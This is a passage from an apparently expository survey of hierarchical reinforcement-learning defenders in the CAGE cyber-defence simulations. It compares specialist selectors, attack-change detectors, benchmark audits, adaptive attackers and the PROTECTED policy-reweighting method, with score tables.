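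The attacker and defender each take one action per step. The attacker can scan a subnet for hosts, scan a host's ports, exploit a service, raise its access to administrator level, or disrupt the operational server. The defender can analyse a host, end malicious processes, restore the host to a clean state, or set up a decoy service that wastes the attacker's time. The attacker starts with a foothold on one user machine that the defender cannot clean, which rules out trivial defences.

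The defender observes four bits per host, or 52 in total. They indicate whether the attacker has scanned or exploited the host and what access the attacker seems to have. These readings are incomplete, but the attacker doesn't falsify them. Actions on both sides sometimes fail by chance.

The reward is never positive, so a perfect score is 0. At each step, the defender loses 0.1 for every ordinary host and 1 for every server on which the attacker has administrator access. It also loses 1 when it restores a host and 10 when the operational server is disrupted. If the attacker has administrator access to two ordinary hosts and one enterprise server while the defender restores another machine, the reward for that step is −0.2 − 1 − 1 = −2.2.

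Two scripted attackers try to disrupt the operational server. B-line starts with the network's layout and takes a nearly optimal route to that server. Meander has to discover the layout and tries to take over each subnet before moving to the next. A third script, Sleep, does nothing.

Defenders of this kind are still research systems. According to *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of a later edition's benchmark, no known defender in production learned its responses by reinforcement learning.

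### Two frozen specialists

Foley and Highnam trained each specialist with PPO in episodes of 100 steps until its reward stopped improving. They added a curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for trying actions whose outcomes it cannot yet predict. They report that the bonus made the B-line specialist's reward nearly twice as good.

They then trained the selector, drawing one of the two attackers at random for each episode. At every step the selector picks a specialist, which chooses the defensive action. Foley and Highnam list fine-tuning the specialists through the selector as future work, so the specialists evidently stayed fixed at this stage. The team reports in its code notes (Ecosyste.ms, *Team Mindrake's hierarchical RL solution to the first CybORG CAGE challenge*) that the selector worked best when it observed only one step of the environment.

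Freezing the specialists avoids most of the non-stationarity that affects MLAH, and the attacker stays the same for a whole episode. The specialists cannot adapt to a different attacker, but they didn't need to in the contest, because entrants could train against the same scripts that the organisers used for scoring.

Both specialists are adversary-aware, and the hidden condition is which attacker is present, not whether there is one. A wrong choice therefore leaves the network with a defence meant for a different attacker, whereas in MLAH it results in a missed attack or a false alarm.

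The closest case to nominal conditions is an episode with Sleep, in which the agent always got a perfect score of 0 without a nominal sub-policy. This was fairly easy because restoring a host is the only defensive action with a direct penalty, so the agent can keep analysing hosts and setting up decoys in a quiet network without losing points. In a real company, defensive measures may interrupt people's work, and a separate nominal sub-policy could then be useful.

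### Learned, perfect and random selection

To find out how much the selector contributed, Foley and Highnam compared it with an oracle, a selector that chose at random, and each specialist on its own.

| Defender | Score against B-line | Score against Meander | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line specialist alone | −10.80 | −61.05 | −35.93 |
| Meander specialist alone | −38.52 | −7.06 | −22.79 |
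| Learned selector | −11.01 | −5.84 | −8.43 |
| Oracle selector | −10.7 | −6.12 | −8.41 |
| Random selector | −41.68 | −33.52 | −37.6 |

Each specialist does well against its own attacker and badly against the other. The learned selector gets nearly all the benefit of both, averaging 0.02 points below the oracle.

The learned selector's lead over the oracle against Meander is too small to be evidence that it found a better way to combine the specialists. The oracle always uses the Meander specialist against Meander, so the 0.94-point gap between the oracle's score and that specialist's score alone probably comes from chance in the simulation. The table gives no standard deviations, so it can show only that the learned selector performed about as well as the oracle.

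The random selector is a weak baseline. Against B-line it scored −41.68, worse than using the wrong specialist throughout. If it had picked one specialist per episode, its expected score would have been about −25, halfway between the two specialists' results. Foley and Highnam don't specify how often it chose, but the low score suggests that it switched within episodes and that the switching itself lowered the score, perhaps because neither specialist could carry out a plan over several steps. A designer who knew nothing about the attacker would do better to use the Meander specialist all the time, for an average of −22.79. The learned selector beats that average by about 14 points, compared with 29 points over the random selector.

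The table also has no results for a single policy trained against both attackers. It shows that switching beats a specialist trained against only one of them, which is much easier than beating a policy trained against both.

### How often the selector recognises the attacker

The follow-up uses the simulator from the second contest, which gives the defender many more actions, so its scores can't be compared with those in the table above. Foley and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes, each against B-line or Meander, chosen at random, and checked whether the selector had identified the attacker after four steps. They also scored the learned selector's choice at every step of 100-step episodes. The last column of the table below is the unweighted average of the other two.

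| Selector | Correct for B-line | Correct for Meander | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, after four steps | 76.8% | 0.0% | 38.4% |
| PPO, every step of 100 | 30.3% | 42.9% | 36.6% |
| Bandit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hand-written rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each percentage is a share of one attacker's episodes, not of all 1,000, since some rows have 100% in both columns. After four steps, the PPO selector picked correctly in 76.8% of B-line episodes and in none of the Meander episodes.

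A bias towards B-line cannot fully explain these figures. A selector that picked the B-line specialist with a fixed probability of 80%, regardless of the evidence, would be right in 80% of B-line episodes and 20% of Meander episodes. The two figures would add up to 100% for any fixed probability, but the PPO selector's figures add up to 76.8% after four steps and 73.2% over whole episodes. If it had only two possible answers, it was less accurate than a coin toss, and reversing every answer would have raised its average accuracy above 60%.

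The bandit could answer B-line, Meander or no attacker, but Foley and colleagues don't state whether the PPO selector could also answer "no attacker". If it could, random guessing would be right a third of the time, and the selector did slightly better than that. It is also unclear which version they tested, because they label it "PPO with curiosity", while the team's notes on Ecosyste.ms describe a selector trained without curiosity. The selector they tested never recognised Meander after four steps, and over whole episodes it was wrong more often than right about both attackers.

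### A lookup table and a rule

To design better selectors, Foley and colleagues recorded the attackers' actions and drew them as graphs. The graphs showed that B-line quickly goes deep into the network, while Meander first explores broadly. They used this difference to write a simple rule. If the attacker scans two different hosts within the first four steps, it is Meander. Otherwise, it is B-line or there is no attacker.

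The defender can give a reliable answer after about four steps at the earliest. The first unambiguous sign of malice is an attacker gaining user access to a new host. This takes at least three actions, so the defender can first observe it on the fourth step.

The other selector learns the same distinction from examples, using a bandit algorithm, which tries several options and keeps the average reward for each. It looks at the last four steps and keeps separate averages for each sequence it has seen. It earns 1 for naming the attacker correctly and −1 for a mistake. If it has answered "Meander" four times after some sequence and been right three times, the average for that answer is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. It gives the answer with the highest average, except 1% of the time, when it picks at random. The result is essentially a lookup table, and training it took only 15,000 steps.

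Both methods use information that the contest-winning selector lacked, including four steps of history instead of one. The bandit also learns from the attacker's true identity, and the rule relies on its designers' study of the scripts. MLAH's selector has no such labels.

The bandit and the rule each choose a specialist once per episode. This prevents chattering, but they then cannot correct a mistake or respond if the attacker changes tactics later. If a B-line variant happened to scan two hosts at the start, the rule would leave the wrong specialist in place for the rest of the episode.

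### Perfect identification adds little reward

Foley and colleagues also trained new specialists. The new Meander specialist has a deeper network and no curiosity bonus. One of two new B-line specialists receives a simpler observation, with two numbers per host plus one for whether the specialist's last action succeeded. The table below uses that version and shows the sum of the average scores for episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps.

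| Selector | Specialists | Total against B-line | Total against Meander | Overall total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | old | −32.5 | −75.4 | −107.9 |
| PPO | new | −23.5 | −39.9 | −63.4 |
| Bandit | new | −22.9 | −34.5 | −57.4 |
| Hand-written rule | new | −22.9 | −34.2 | −57.2 |

(One of the old specialists' scores appears without a minus sign in the paper. Since no score can be positive, the totals treat it as negative.)

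Better specialists improved the total by 44.5 points. Replacing the PPO selector with a rule that always chose the right specialist added only about 6 more, nearly all of it against Meander. In 100-step episodes against Meander, the rule raised the score from −21.21 to −17.32, a gain much larger than the sampling error of about 0.2 in each average. Against B-line at the same length, the improvement from −13.14 to −13.06 could easily be chance.

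The PPO selector scored much better against Meander than its accuracy would suggest. It was wrong about Meander on 57.1% of steps. In 100-step episodes against Meander, the new B-line specialist alone scores −269.64 and the Meander specialist −17.71, so the selector would have scored about −162 if it had lost reward in proportion to its errors. It scored −21.21. The estimate assumes that every error put the wrong specialist in charge and that the selector was equally inaccurate with the new specialists. Even so, the gap is so wide that most of the errors must have come when they did little harm.

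This has several plausible explanations. The specialists defend the same network with the same set of actions, so on many steps both may choose a sensible one. Early in an episode, the attacker hasn't yet gained administrator access to anything that loses the defender points, so a wrong choice may have no immediate effect. The accuracy figures also count every step equally, whereas the score can depend on a few critical steps, such as the one before the attacker reaches a server.

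The PPO selector was also trained to maximise reward, not to identify the attacker. Suppose the current observation fits B-line and Meander equally well. Using the Meander specialist against B-line would lose 5 points at this stage, because B-line moves fast, while using the B-line specialist against Meander would lose 1. Always using the B-line specialist would then lose 0.5 points on average, compared with 2.5 for the Meander specialist. A selector that maximises reward should therefore pick the B-line specialist every time, which makes its accuracy 100% for B-line and 0% for Meander. The actual result after four steps is also skewed towards B-line, though Foley and colleagues did not test this explanation.

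A selector that uses one specialist for a whole episode is limited by how well that specialist performs. In 100-step episodes, the new specialists alone scored −12.95 and −17.71 against their own attackers. With the rule as selector, the pair scored −13.06 and −17.32, so better identification could have improved the results by almost nothing.

Accurate selection still matters when a specialist is very narrow. The new B-line specialist does better than the old one against B-line but worse against Meander, scoring −269.64 compared with −201.13. The new Meander specialist does much better against its unfamiliar attacker, B-line, scoring −24.91. Used alone against both attackers, it averages −21.3, while the pair with the rule averages −15.2. Switching therefore gains about 6 points per episode over this one policy, almost entirely from the B-line episodes.

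### The second contest and the voting ensemble

The second contest was open for entries from 1 April to 11 July 2022, according to *Call for Submissions* (2022) by DST Group, the Australian defence research agency. A defender's final score was the sum of its average rewards against each attacker in episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps.

A team from Cardiff University won with −54.57. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), the organisers' account of the contest, describes the winning entry as hierarchical PPO combined with a heuristic. According to *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022), the team that won the first contest took third, fourth and fifth place with variants of its own hierarchical agent, at −57.05, −57.29 and −57.46. The PPO selector's total was −63.4, about six points worse than these. That difference is small next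 to the improvement from the new specialists, but in such a close contest it would have put even the team's best entry behind both of the ensembles that Wolk and colleagues submitted.

One of those ensembles, which doesn't try to identify the attacker, took second place. Wolk and colleagues trained many PPO policies with different settings and different proportions of B-line and Meander episodes. In a single ensemble, each policy proposes an action and the ensemble takes the most common one. If there is a tie, policies that scored better in earlier tests get more weight. The second-placed entry combined five ensembles with a total of 37 policies. It scored −57.14 when Wolk and colleagues reran it, which is why this score is slightly below the official score of the third-placed entry.

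The following totals add up the midpoints of the confidence intervals that Kiely and colleagues report.

| Place | Defender | Total against B-line | Total against Meander | Overall total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hierarchical PPO with a heuristic | −23.6 | −30.9 | −54.6 |
| 2 | Voting ensemble | −20.7 | −36.2 | −56.9 |
| 3 | Hierarchical PPO from the first contest's winners | −22.5 | −34.5 | −57.1 |
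| 8 | Single PPO policy trained on both attackers in turn | −34.8 | −35.3 | −70.1 |
| 14 | Hierarchy that splits action from target | −30.5 | −89.2 | −119.7 |

The winner owed its lead entirely to Meander. Against B-line, the ensemble was nearly 3 points better.

The eighth-placed entry, a single policy trained against both attackers, provides the comparison that was missing from the first contest. It finished about 13 points behind the third-placed hierarchical agent, and was almost as good against Meander but much worse against B-line. This supports the view of Kiely and colleagues that one policy trained against all attackers will be less effective against each of them than a specialist. The comparison isn't controlled, however, because the teams also differed in how they tuned and trained their agents. Another entry that the organisers class as hierarchical totalled about −76, worse than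 the best single policy, so a hierarchy alone did not guarantee success.

The fourteenth-placed entry, which Wolk and colleagues call HPPO, uses a different kind of hierarchy. One policy chooses an action, such as restore or analyse, and the other chooses which host to apply it to. Neither chooses a defence for a particular attacker, so HPPO's result is not evidence about switching between specialists. Kiely and colleagues put it in the same class as the switching agents, and averages for that class therefore combine two different designs.

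Another test by Wolk and colleagues helps explain why the ensemble did so well without identifying the attacker. They trained defenders with complete and accurate observations and assumed a selector that always knew the attacker. This combination scored −54.73, only about 2 points better than the ensemble, and did worse than the ensemble against B-line. They used mostly default training settings, so better-tuned specialists might have benefited more from the extra information. But the result is consistent with the follow-up's finding that the quality of the sub-policies mattered more than recognising the attacker.

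Small differences between entries should be treated with some caution because the simulator had faults. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates et al., 2024) reports that some decoys did not work as intended, only certain exploits reliably triggered the penalty, and the defender's observations missed attacks on some hosts. All entrants faced the same faults, so the ranking is fair for that simulator, but a corrected version might favour different strategies, especially for agents that rely heavily on decoys.

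### Tracking the network instead of naming the attacker

*Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024) presents another alternative to choosing between specialists. Its defender keeps a belief, which is a set of probabilities for what the attacker has already done to each host. After every observation, it updates the belief, simulates possible futures and picks the action with the best expected result.

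In 100-step episodes with an equal chance of B-line or Meander, the new defender scored −14.43 on average and the Cardiff agent −15.28. The standard deviations were 1.99 and 4.18 over three random seeds, so the difference may be due to chance. The Cardiff agent is clearly faster. It decides in about a ten-thousandth of a second, whereas the new defender needed several seconds of search per decision to reach a similar score. With the shortest search time tested, the new defender scored only −21.67. However, it needs no training, whereas the Cardiff agent needs about 2,000 minutes.

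A learned policy can use the same kind of belief without a long search. In *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, Le and Stadler (2025) trained a PPO policy that acts on its estimate of the network's state. They report better results than the Cardiff agent after less training. Their model assumes the attacker follows one fixed strategy, and they trained a separate policy for each attacker. They therefore show that a better state estimate can improve a specialist, but not that one such policy could replace two specialists when the attacker is unknown.

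## Attackers that switch tactics or were never trained against

Defenders in the CAGE contests had trained against the attackers they faced. Wolk and colleagues tested defenders against a slightly unfamiliar attacker by changing one rule in the Meander script. Meander doesn't exploit a host again after succeeding there, so a host that the defender has cleaned stays clean. The new version, RandomMeander, attacks any known host at random, including hosts it already controls and hosts it has lost.

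RandomMeander is a less efficient attacker than Meander because it wastes turns on hosts it already controls. A defender that did nothing lost less to RandomMeander than to Meander, but most of the trained defenders lost more to RandomMeander. The table gives average scores over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

| Defender | Against Meander | Against RandomMeander | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | −972.43 | −794.0 | 18.3% better |
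| Voting ensemble of 37 policies | −19.45 | −26.83 | 37.9% worse |
| Single policy trained on both attackers in turn | −18.24 | −24.68 | 35.3% worse |
| Single tuned PPO policy | −22.82 | −37.54 | 64.5% worse |
| Hierarchy that splits action from target | −57.89 | −42.08 | 27.3% better |

The losses are modest in points, about 7 for the ensemble and 15 for the tuned policy. One likely cause is that the defenders had never faced an attacker that returns to a host after losing it, so they had no reason to learn to guard a cleaned host.

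This test did not include a switching hierarchy. The only hierarchy in the table is of a different kind, and it had the worst score of the trained defenders against RandomMeander. A selector can only choose among the sub-policies it has, and neither of Foley and colleagues' specialists trained against this script. RandomMeander probably scans the network the same way as Meander, so their hand-written rule would select the Meander specialist. That is the sensible choice, but the specialist would have the same gap in its training as the policies in the table. How much performance it would lose is unknown.

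Changes to the network hurt performance more than the new attacker did. When Wolk and colleagues swapped two enterprise servers, including their operating systems, the voting ensemble's total over all episode lengths fell from −57 to −172. Each bit of the observation refers to a particular host, and the decoys the policies had learned to use no longer suited the machines. A selector that reads the same bits would be exposed to the same problem.

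### RedSwitch changes tactics during an episode

In *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2024) built RedSwitch, an attacker that starts as Meander and switches to B-line at a random step between 10 and 30. This imitates an intruder who explores the network before heading for the operational server.

Against RedSwitch, the bandit and the hand-written rule of Foley and colleagues would both correctly classify the attacker's behaviour as Meander at step four. Because they choose a specialist only once, the Meander specialist would still be in control for the last 70 to 90 steps of a 100-step episode, when the attacker follows B-line. Better accuracy at step four cannot help, because the attacker has not yet done anything to reveal the later change.

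How much harm this does depends on how well the wrong specialist performs. Against B-line, Foley and colleagues' newer Meander specialist is only about 12 points worse than the B-line specialist, but the B-line specialist does extremely badly against Meander. An attacker that changed from B-line to Meander could therefore do much more harm than RedSwitch, but Potteiger and colleagues did not test such an attacker.

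Their defender is a behaviour tree, which runs through checks and actions in a fixed order at every step. The first branch checks whether the current specialist still suits the attacker and, if not, selects another. The specialist then picks the type of action, and later branches carry it out, such as analysing a host, restoring it or setting up a decoy. A genetic algorithm assembled the tree in a simplified game about containing a fire, where the tree scored as well as one designed by hand.

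The tree lets an engineer see when the defender switches, but a recurrent network classifies the attacker as Meander or B-line from the last five observations. Potteiger and colleagues trained the network on 100,000 observations, which an oracle had labelled with the attacker's true strategy at each step. They trained the two specialists separately with PPO.

Over 1,000 episodes against RedSwitch, the Cardiff agent averaged −32.03 when it chose its specialist only once. The learned selector averaged −19.56, and an oracle selector that switched perfectly averaged −17.84. The learned selector therefore achieved 88% of the oracle's improvement over choosing once.

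This shows that a short history is enough to detect a change between two known strategies. It is weaker evidence about other changes, because the network trained on examples of the same switch in the same direction. The comparison also leaves out selectors that choose at every step without such labels, like the PPO selector that won the first contest.

### An alarm for unfamiliar transitions

A classifier that can only output "Meander" or "B-line" will mislabel any other attacker. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos, 2024) added a detector for situations that are "out of distribution", meaning unlike the data used in training.

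The detector records transitions, each consisting of an observation, the defender's action and the next observation. Samaddar and colleagues ran their defender for 10,000 episodes of 100 steps against each script, which gave a million transitions per attacker. During operation, the detector looks up the latest transition in the records for the attacker the defender currently assumes it faces. It raises an alarm if the transition's estimated probability is at or below a threshold. With a threshold of zero, it raises an alarm only for transitions that never occurred in those records.

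Samaddar and colleagues measured false alarms in 1,000 episodes against each of the known attackers, without any change of tactics.

| Threshold | Episodes with an alarm, Meander | Episodes with an alarm, B-line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 782 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The jump between the first two rows may arise because transitions that are individually rare can be common together. If the probability is a transition's share of all the records, as the paper's definition suggests, a threshold of 0.00001 flags any transition that occurred no more than ten times in a million records. If such transitions made up 5% of all steps, more than 99% of 100-step episodes would contain at least one. Samaddar and colleagues therefore used a threshold of zero.

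Samaddar and colleagues report that, against RedSwitch, the alarm came one step after the attacker changed tactics. The defender then restored the affected host and switched specialists on the following step. The restore was necessary because without it, the B-line specialist took over a network in a state that had not occurred in its training, and the alarms continued even though the right specialist was active. When the defender did restore the host, the number of alarms per episode ranged from zero to two. Since RedSwitch changes tactics in every episode, a count of zero suggests that the detector missed some changes, but they do not report how many.

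Samaddar and colleagues also removed the B-line specialist and its records, so that B-line became an unknown attacker. The detector still raised alarms, and many more per episode than in the version that knew B-line. A selector could use this difference. If the alarms stop after a switch, the new specialist probably fits, and if they continue after every available switch, none of the specialists fits. The detector cannot supply the missing policy, so they propose handing such cases to a human expert.

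Because the method looks at one transition at a time, an attacker who combined familiar transitions in an unfamiliar order would not set off the alarm. The method also depends on the network having few reachable states, as it does in this simulator. On a live network, new software or an unusual user could produce many transitions that never occurred in training.

### False alarms against delay

A selector that reacts to weak evidence switches too often, and one that waits for strong evidence leaves the wrong specialist in charge for longer. Suppose that an unusual observation occurs on 5% of steps in steady conditions and on 50% of steps after the attacker has changed tactics, independently each time. The selector switches after k unusual observations in a row. If p is the chance of an unusual observation, the average wait for such a run is

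$$\frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{p^2}+\dots+\frac{1}{p^k}$$

This gives the time between false alarms when p = 0.05 and the delay in detecting a real change when p = 0.5. The last two columns add up the losses over 100 steady steps and one change of tactics. They assume that the defender loses 5 points for each false alarm and either 1 or 10 points for each step of delay. In CAGE, the defender loses 1 point per step when the attacker controls a server and 10 when it disrupts the operational server.

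| Unusual observations needed | Steps between false alarms | Steps of delay | Total loss at 1 point per step of delay | Total loss at 10 points per step of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 27 | 45 |
| 2 in a row | 420 | 6 | 7 | 61 |
| 3 in a row | 8,420 | 14 | 14 | 140 |

When delay does little harm, waiting for a second observation is the best of the three rules. When delay does great harm, the selector should switch at once, despite about five false alarms. The best threshold therefore depends on what the attacker can damage at the time, and a selector with one fixed threshold will often switch too early or too late. Better evidence reduces both false alarms and delay. The detector of Samaddar and colleagues did well on both because the scripted attackers produce transitions that are easy to tell apart.

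### How far the benchmark scores can be trusted

All these results come from simulators, and small differences in score may not reflect differences in defence. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, the audit from November 2026, examines this problem in the fourth CAGE contest, where five defending agents share a larger network and many actions take several steps.

The audit reran the field's two reference defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. KEEP is a policy that represents the network as a graph. Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024) presented H-MARL Expert in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*. It is a hierarchy whose sub-policies specialise in tasks, such as investigating or recovering hosts, rather than in particular attackers. An expert-written rule chooses among the sub-policies.

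Singh and colleagues also trained a selector to replace that rule. They trained the sub-policies first, because a poorly trained sub-policy can make the right choice look wrong and so bias the selector. The rule still did better than the learned selector in most of their experiments. According to the audit, the published scores are −129.53 with the rule and −181.62 with the learned selector.

Both reference scores proved repeatable. KEEP averaged −191.34 in the audit, compared with a published −193.68, and H-MARL Expert −131.34, compared with −129.53. What the scores measure is less clear:

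- **Hidden charges.** Every order to restore a host costs the team one point, which the contest's reward tables do not list. H-MARL restores hosts about half as often as KEEP, and this accounts for 40.3 of the 50.9 points between them in the audit's paired runs.
- **Chance.** The contest's evaluation script fixes the random seed for the network but not for the policy. Repeated runs of the same KEEP policy on the same 100 episodes differed by up to 14.9 points, while the top two entries on the leaderboard are only 4.65 points apart.
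- **Retraining.** Three new training runs of KEEP, with some faults in its training code repaired, ended with averages between −317 and −190. One released policy therefore says little about what the method usually achieves.

The choice of attacker affected scores the most. The audit's harsher script, Wrecker, uses the same actions as the contest's attacker but gains full control of hosts sooner and spends more of its time doing damage. Against Wrecker, KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL's from −136 to −843. H-MARL stayed ahead, but both defenders lost about six times as much as before. So a good score against the standard script is poor evidence of robustness, even against an attacker that uses no new techniques.

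A selector or emergency override added to an existing defender can lose orders, because the simulator discards any new order sent to an agent that is still carrying out an action. It gives no error message, and it applies the penalty for a restore even when it discards the order. The audit tested a rule that was given the hosts the attacker held and ordered the agents to restore them. Under Wrecker, 60.5% of these orders took effect with KEEP and 35.8% with H-MARL. Holding each order until the agent was free improved the scores by 173 and 316 points per episode, respectively. These gains include the effect of the rule's 32-step pause after every order, whether or not the order took effect.

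Both reference defenders check whether an agent is busy, so they don't lose their own actions in this way. But a restore takes five steps, and a newly selected specialist would have to wait for it to finish, adding to the detection delay. Actions in the second contest take one step, so the problem does not affect the results for RandomMeander or RedSwitch.

The audit also covered five published tables that compare CAGE 4 agents. None of them gives full details of the agent versions, the episode sampling, what was scored and which attacker the agents faced, so rankings of learned and hierarchical defenders across those papers are unreliable.

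### Attackers that adapt to the defence

RandomMeander, RedSwitch and Wrecker are fixed scripts that were not fitted to any particular defender. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) show in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* that finding the best stealthy attack on an agent is a Markov decision process, which standard planning and learning methods can solve efficiently. For such an attacker, a frozen selector and its sub-policies are part of the environment, so it can learn to cause or avoid whatever makes the selector switch.

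The closest published test on a hierarchical defender is *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026), which trained a language model to plan attacks in simulation, using the outcomes as its reward. Each defender stayed fixed and faced an attacker trained specifically against it. *Trident* also trained a conventional reinforcement learning attacker for comparison.

| Defender | Standard script | Conventional trained attacker | Language-model attacker |
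|---|---|---|---|
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −272 | −850 |
| Second H-MARL version | −941 | −315 | −2,242 |
| Graph policy | −202 | −311 | −2,084 |
| Independent PPO agents | −171 | −262 | −1,717 |

H-MARL Expert held up best against the language-model attacker, but the other H-MARL version had the lowest score, so a hierarchy alone does not protect a defender. Masukawa and colleagues did not examine whether the selectors or the sub-policies caused the poor results. The results also depend heavily on the attacker's method. The conventional attacker did only moderate extra damage to three of the four defenders, so a designer who tested only that attacker would have judged those three far more robust than they were.

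The illusory attacks of Franzmeyer and colleagues exploit a similar weakness in attack detectors. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites work in which agents trained for robustness were still vulnerable to suitably chosen perturbations.

A defender can be trained further against the new attacker. Singh and colleagues report that their sub-policies adapt to changed attackers with little extra training, and Masukawa and colleagues propose training attackers and defenders in alternation. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) suggests that a single round will not be enough. In that study, opponents were trained that reliably beat strong agents in simulated contests between humanoid robots. Further training protected an agent against one such opponent, but repeating the attack training produced another that could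 beat it. Adding a new specialist for each known attack would probably have the same problem.

McMahan and colleagues instead treat defence as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a policy first and assumes that the attacker will respond as well as possible. Foley and colleagues' scores suggest how much such an attacker could hurt a selector. With perfect identification, their pair of specialists never averages worse than −17.71. But if an attacker can imitate either strategy until the selector has made its choice for the episode, a selector that trusts the evidence can end up using the B-line specialist against Meander, where it scores −269.64.

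The safest response to such an attacker is to ignore the misleading evidence and choose between the specialists at random, picking the Meander specialist about 97% of the time. The expected score is then −24.6 against either strategy. Always using the Meander specialist guarantees −24.9, so the second specialist adds only a third of a point against a good enough imitator.

This calculation assumes that imitation has no drawback for the attacker and that the selector cannot revise its choice. In practice, an attacker uses up steps imitating B-line, and the defender can detect a wrong choice from the rewards that follow. A defender that keeps adjusting its choice during deployment can use those rewards to limit its regret when the attacker changes.

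## PROTECTED: reweighting a set of trained policies during deployment

*Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents PROTECTED ("pre-training non-dominated policies towards online adaptation"), a defence that trains a small set of policies in advance and then freezes them. During deployment, it picks one policy at random for each episode and then adjusts the selection probabilities according to the reward, without trying to detect whether an attack is under way.

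Most robust training prepares a single policy for the worst attack, which can make the policy needlessly cautious when the attack is weak or absent. Liu and colleagues argue that real attacks are often weaker than the worst case, because the attacker may first have to get past protected sensors and the most damaging attack is hard to learn.

### Which policies are worth keeping

The invented returns below show how three policies might do against three attackers.

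| Policy | No attack | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 75 | 50 | 25 |

A does worse than C under the strong attack, and B does worse than C without an attack. But tossing a coin between A and B before each episode earns 80, 55 and 30 on average, 5 points more than C in every column, so A and B together dominate C. Leaving C out does no harm, because against any given attacker either A or B does at least as well.

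A policy is non-dominated if no mixture of the other policies does at least as well against every attacker. If C earned 70 under the weak attack, it would be non-dominated, because no mixture of A and B can earn more than 60 there.

### Finding the policies one at a time

Training adds policies to the set one by one. Write J(π, ν) for the return of policy π against attacker ν, and ω for a mixture of the k policies found so far. The next policy is

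$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\omega}\;\max_{\nu}\;\Big(J(\pi,\nu)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi'\sim\omega}\,J(\pi',\nu)\Big)$$

A candidate's score is its largest lead, under any attacker, over the mixture of existing policies that makes this lead as small as possible. Training starts with A, which has the highest return in the payoff table, 100. B comes next because it leads A by 60 points under the strong attack, while C leads A by only 25. The search then ends because C trails the equal mixture of A and B in every column.

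Solving this problem exactly is too hard for neural networks. The practical algorithm trains the new policy and an attacker together by repeating three steps:

1. Find the existing policy that earns the most against the current attacker.
2. Update the attacker to widen the new policy's lead over that existing policy.
3. Update the new policy with PPO to earn more against the attacker.

The attacker therefore looks for conditions in which the new policy would improve on the earlier ones, and these are not necessarily the most damaging conditions. In the experiments, each later policy started from the previous one and trained for half as many steps as the first, so training five policies took three times as many steps as training one. Liu and colleagues put the running time at about twice that of earlier robust methods.

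### Reweighting after each episode

The online update is EXP3, a bandit algorithm designed for rewards that can change arbitrarily. (Thompson sampling, which chooses according to beliefs about each option's reward, is a common alternative.) All policies start with equal weight. After episode t, the probability of choosing policy π becomes

$$\omega_{t+1}(\pi)=\frac{\exp\big(\eta\sum_{s=1}^{t}\hat R_s(\pi)\big)}{\sum_{\pi'}\exp\big(\eta\sum_{s=1}^{t}\hat R_s(\pi')\big)}$$

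Here η sets the speed of learning. The estimate R̂ₛ(π) is the total reward of episode s divided by the probability of choosing π, or zero if another policy acted. The division compensates for unlikely policies being tried less often.

Suppose there are two policies, η is 0.1, and returns lie between 0 and 1. Policy A acts in the first episode and earns 0.8. Its estimate is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which raises its probability from 50% to 54%. Policy B acts next and earns 0.9. Its estimate is 0.9/0.46 = 1.96, which lowers A's probability to 49%. Any positive reward raises the weight of the policy that earned it, even if that policy is poor, so the weights become informative only over many episodes.

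The update changes only a few numbers. Because the policies stay frozen, they cannot exchange roles as MLAH's sub-policies did. But PROTECTED, like MLAH, needs a true reward during operation. It also cannot change policy within an episode.

### What the regret bound covers

Regret here measures how far the agent falls short of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep regret low against every attacker when the agent is compared with all possible policies. In their example, the attacker shows the same reading at every step, so the agent must find the right sequence of actions by trial and error. With two actions and 20 steps, there are more than a million sequences. They note that the result may not apply when false readings stay close to the truth and similar states behave alike.

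With a finite set of K policies, a bound is possible. If episodes last H steps and each step earns between 0 and 1, the expected regret per episode satisfies

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)]}{T}\;\le\;2H\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{T}}+\text{Gap}$$

The gap is the most that any policy outside the set could gain over the best one inside it, against the same attacker. The square-root term measures the loss from trying out the policies. The table gives this term as a share of the maximum possible return.

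| Policies in the set | Bound on the average loss after 800 episodes | Episodes until the bound falls to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 5,300 |
| 5 | 20% | 12,900 |
| 7 | 26% | 21,800 |
| 50 | 99% | 313,000 |

A set of 50 policies has almost no useful guarantee after 800 episodes, but a small set can leave a large gap. Liu and colleagues construct a task with two states in which the attacker can swap the states at any step, like a mirror attack that switches on and off. A ten-step episode allows 1,024 patterns of swapping, and any set with fewer than 1,024 policies has a gap of at least 0.25, out of a maximum return of 10. The set has to be this large because the selector commits to one policy per episode. If it received a signal at each step showing whether the states were swapped, it would need only two sub-policies.

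They also prove that the search for non-dominated policies can shrink the gap to any desired size by adding finitely many policies. The proof assumes that each search finds the true optimum, which PPO does not guarantee, so the size of the gap for the sets they trained is unknown.

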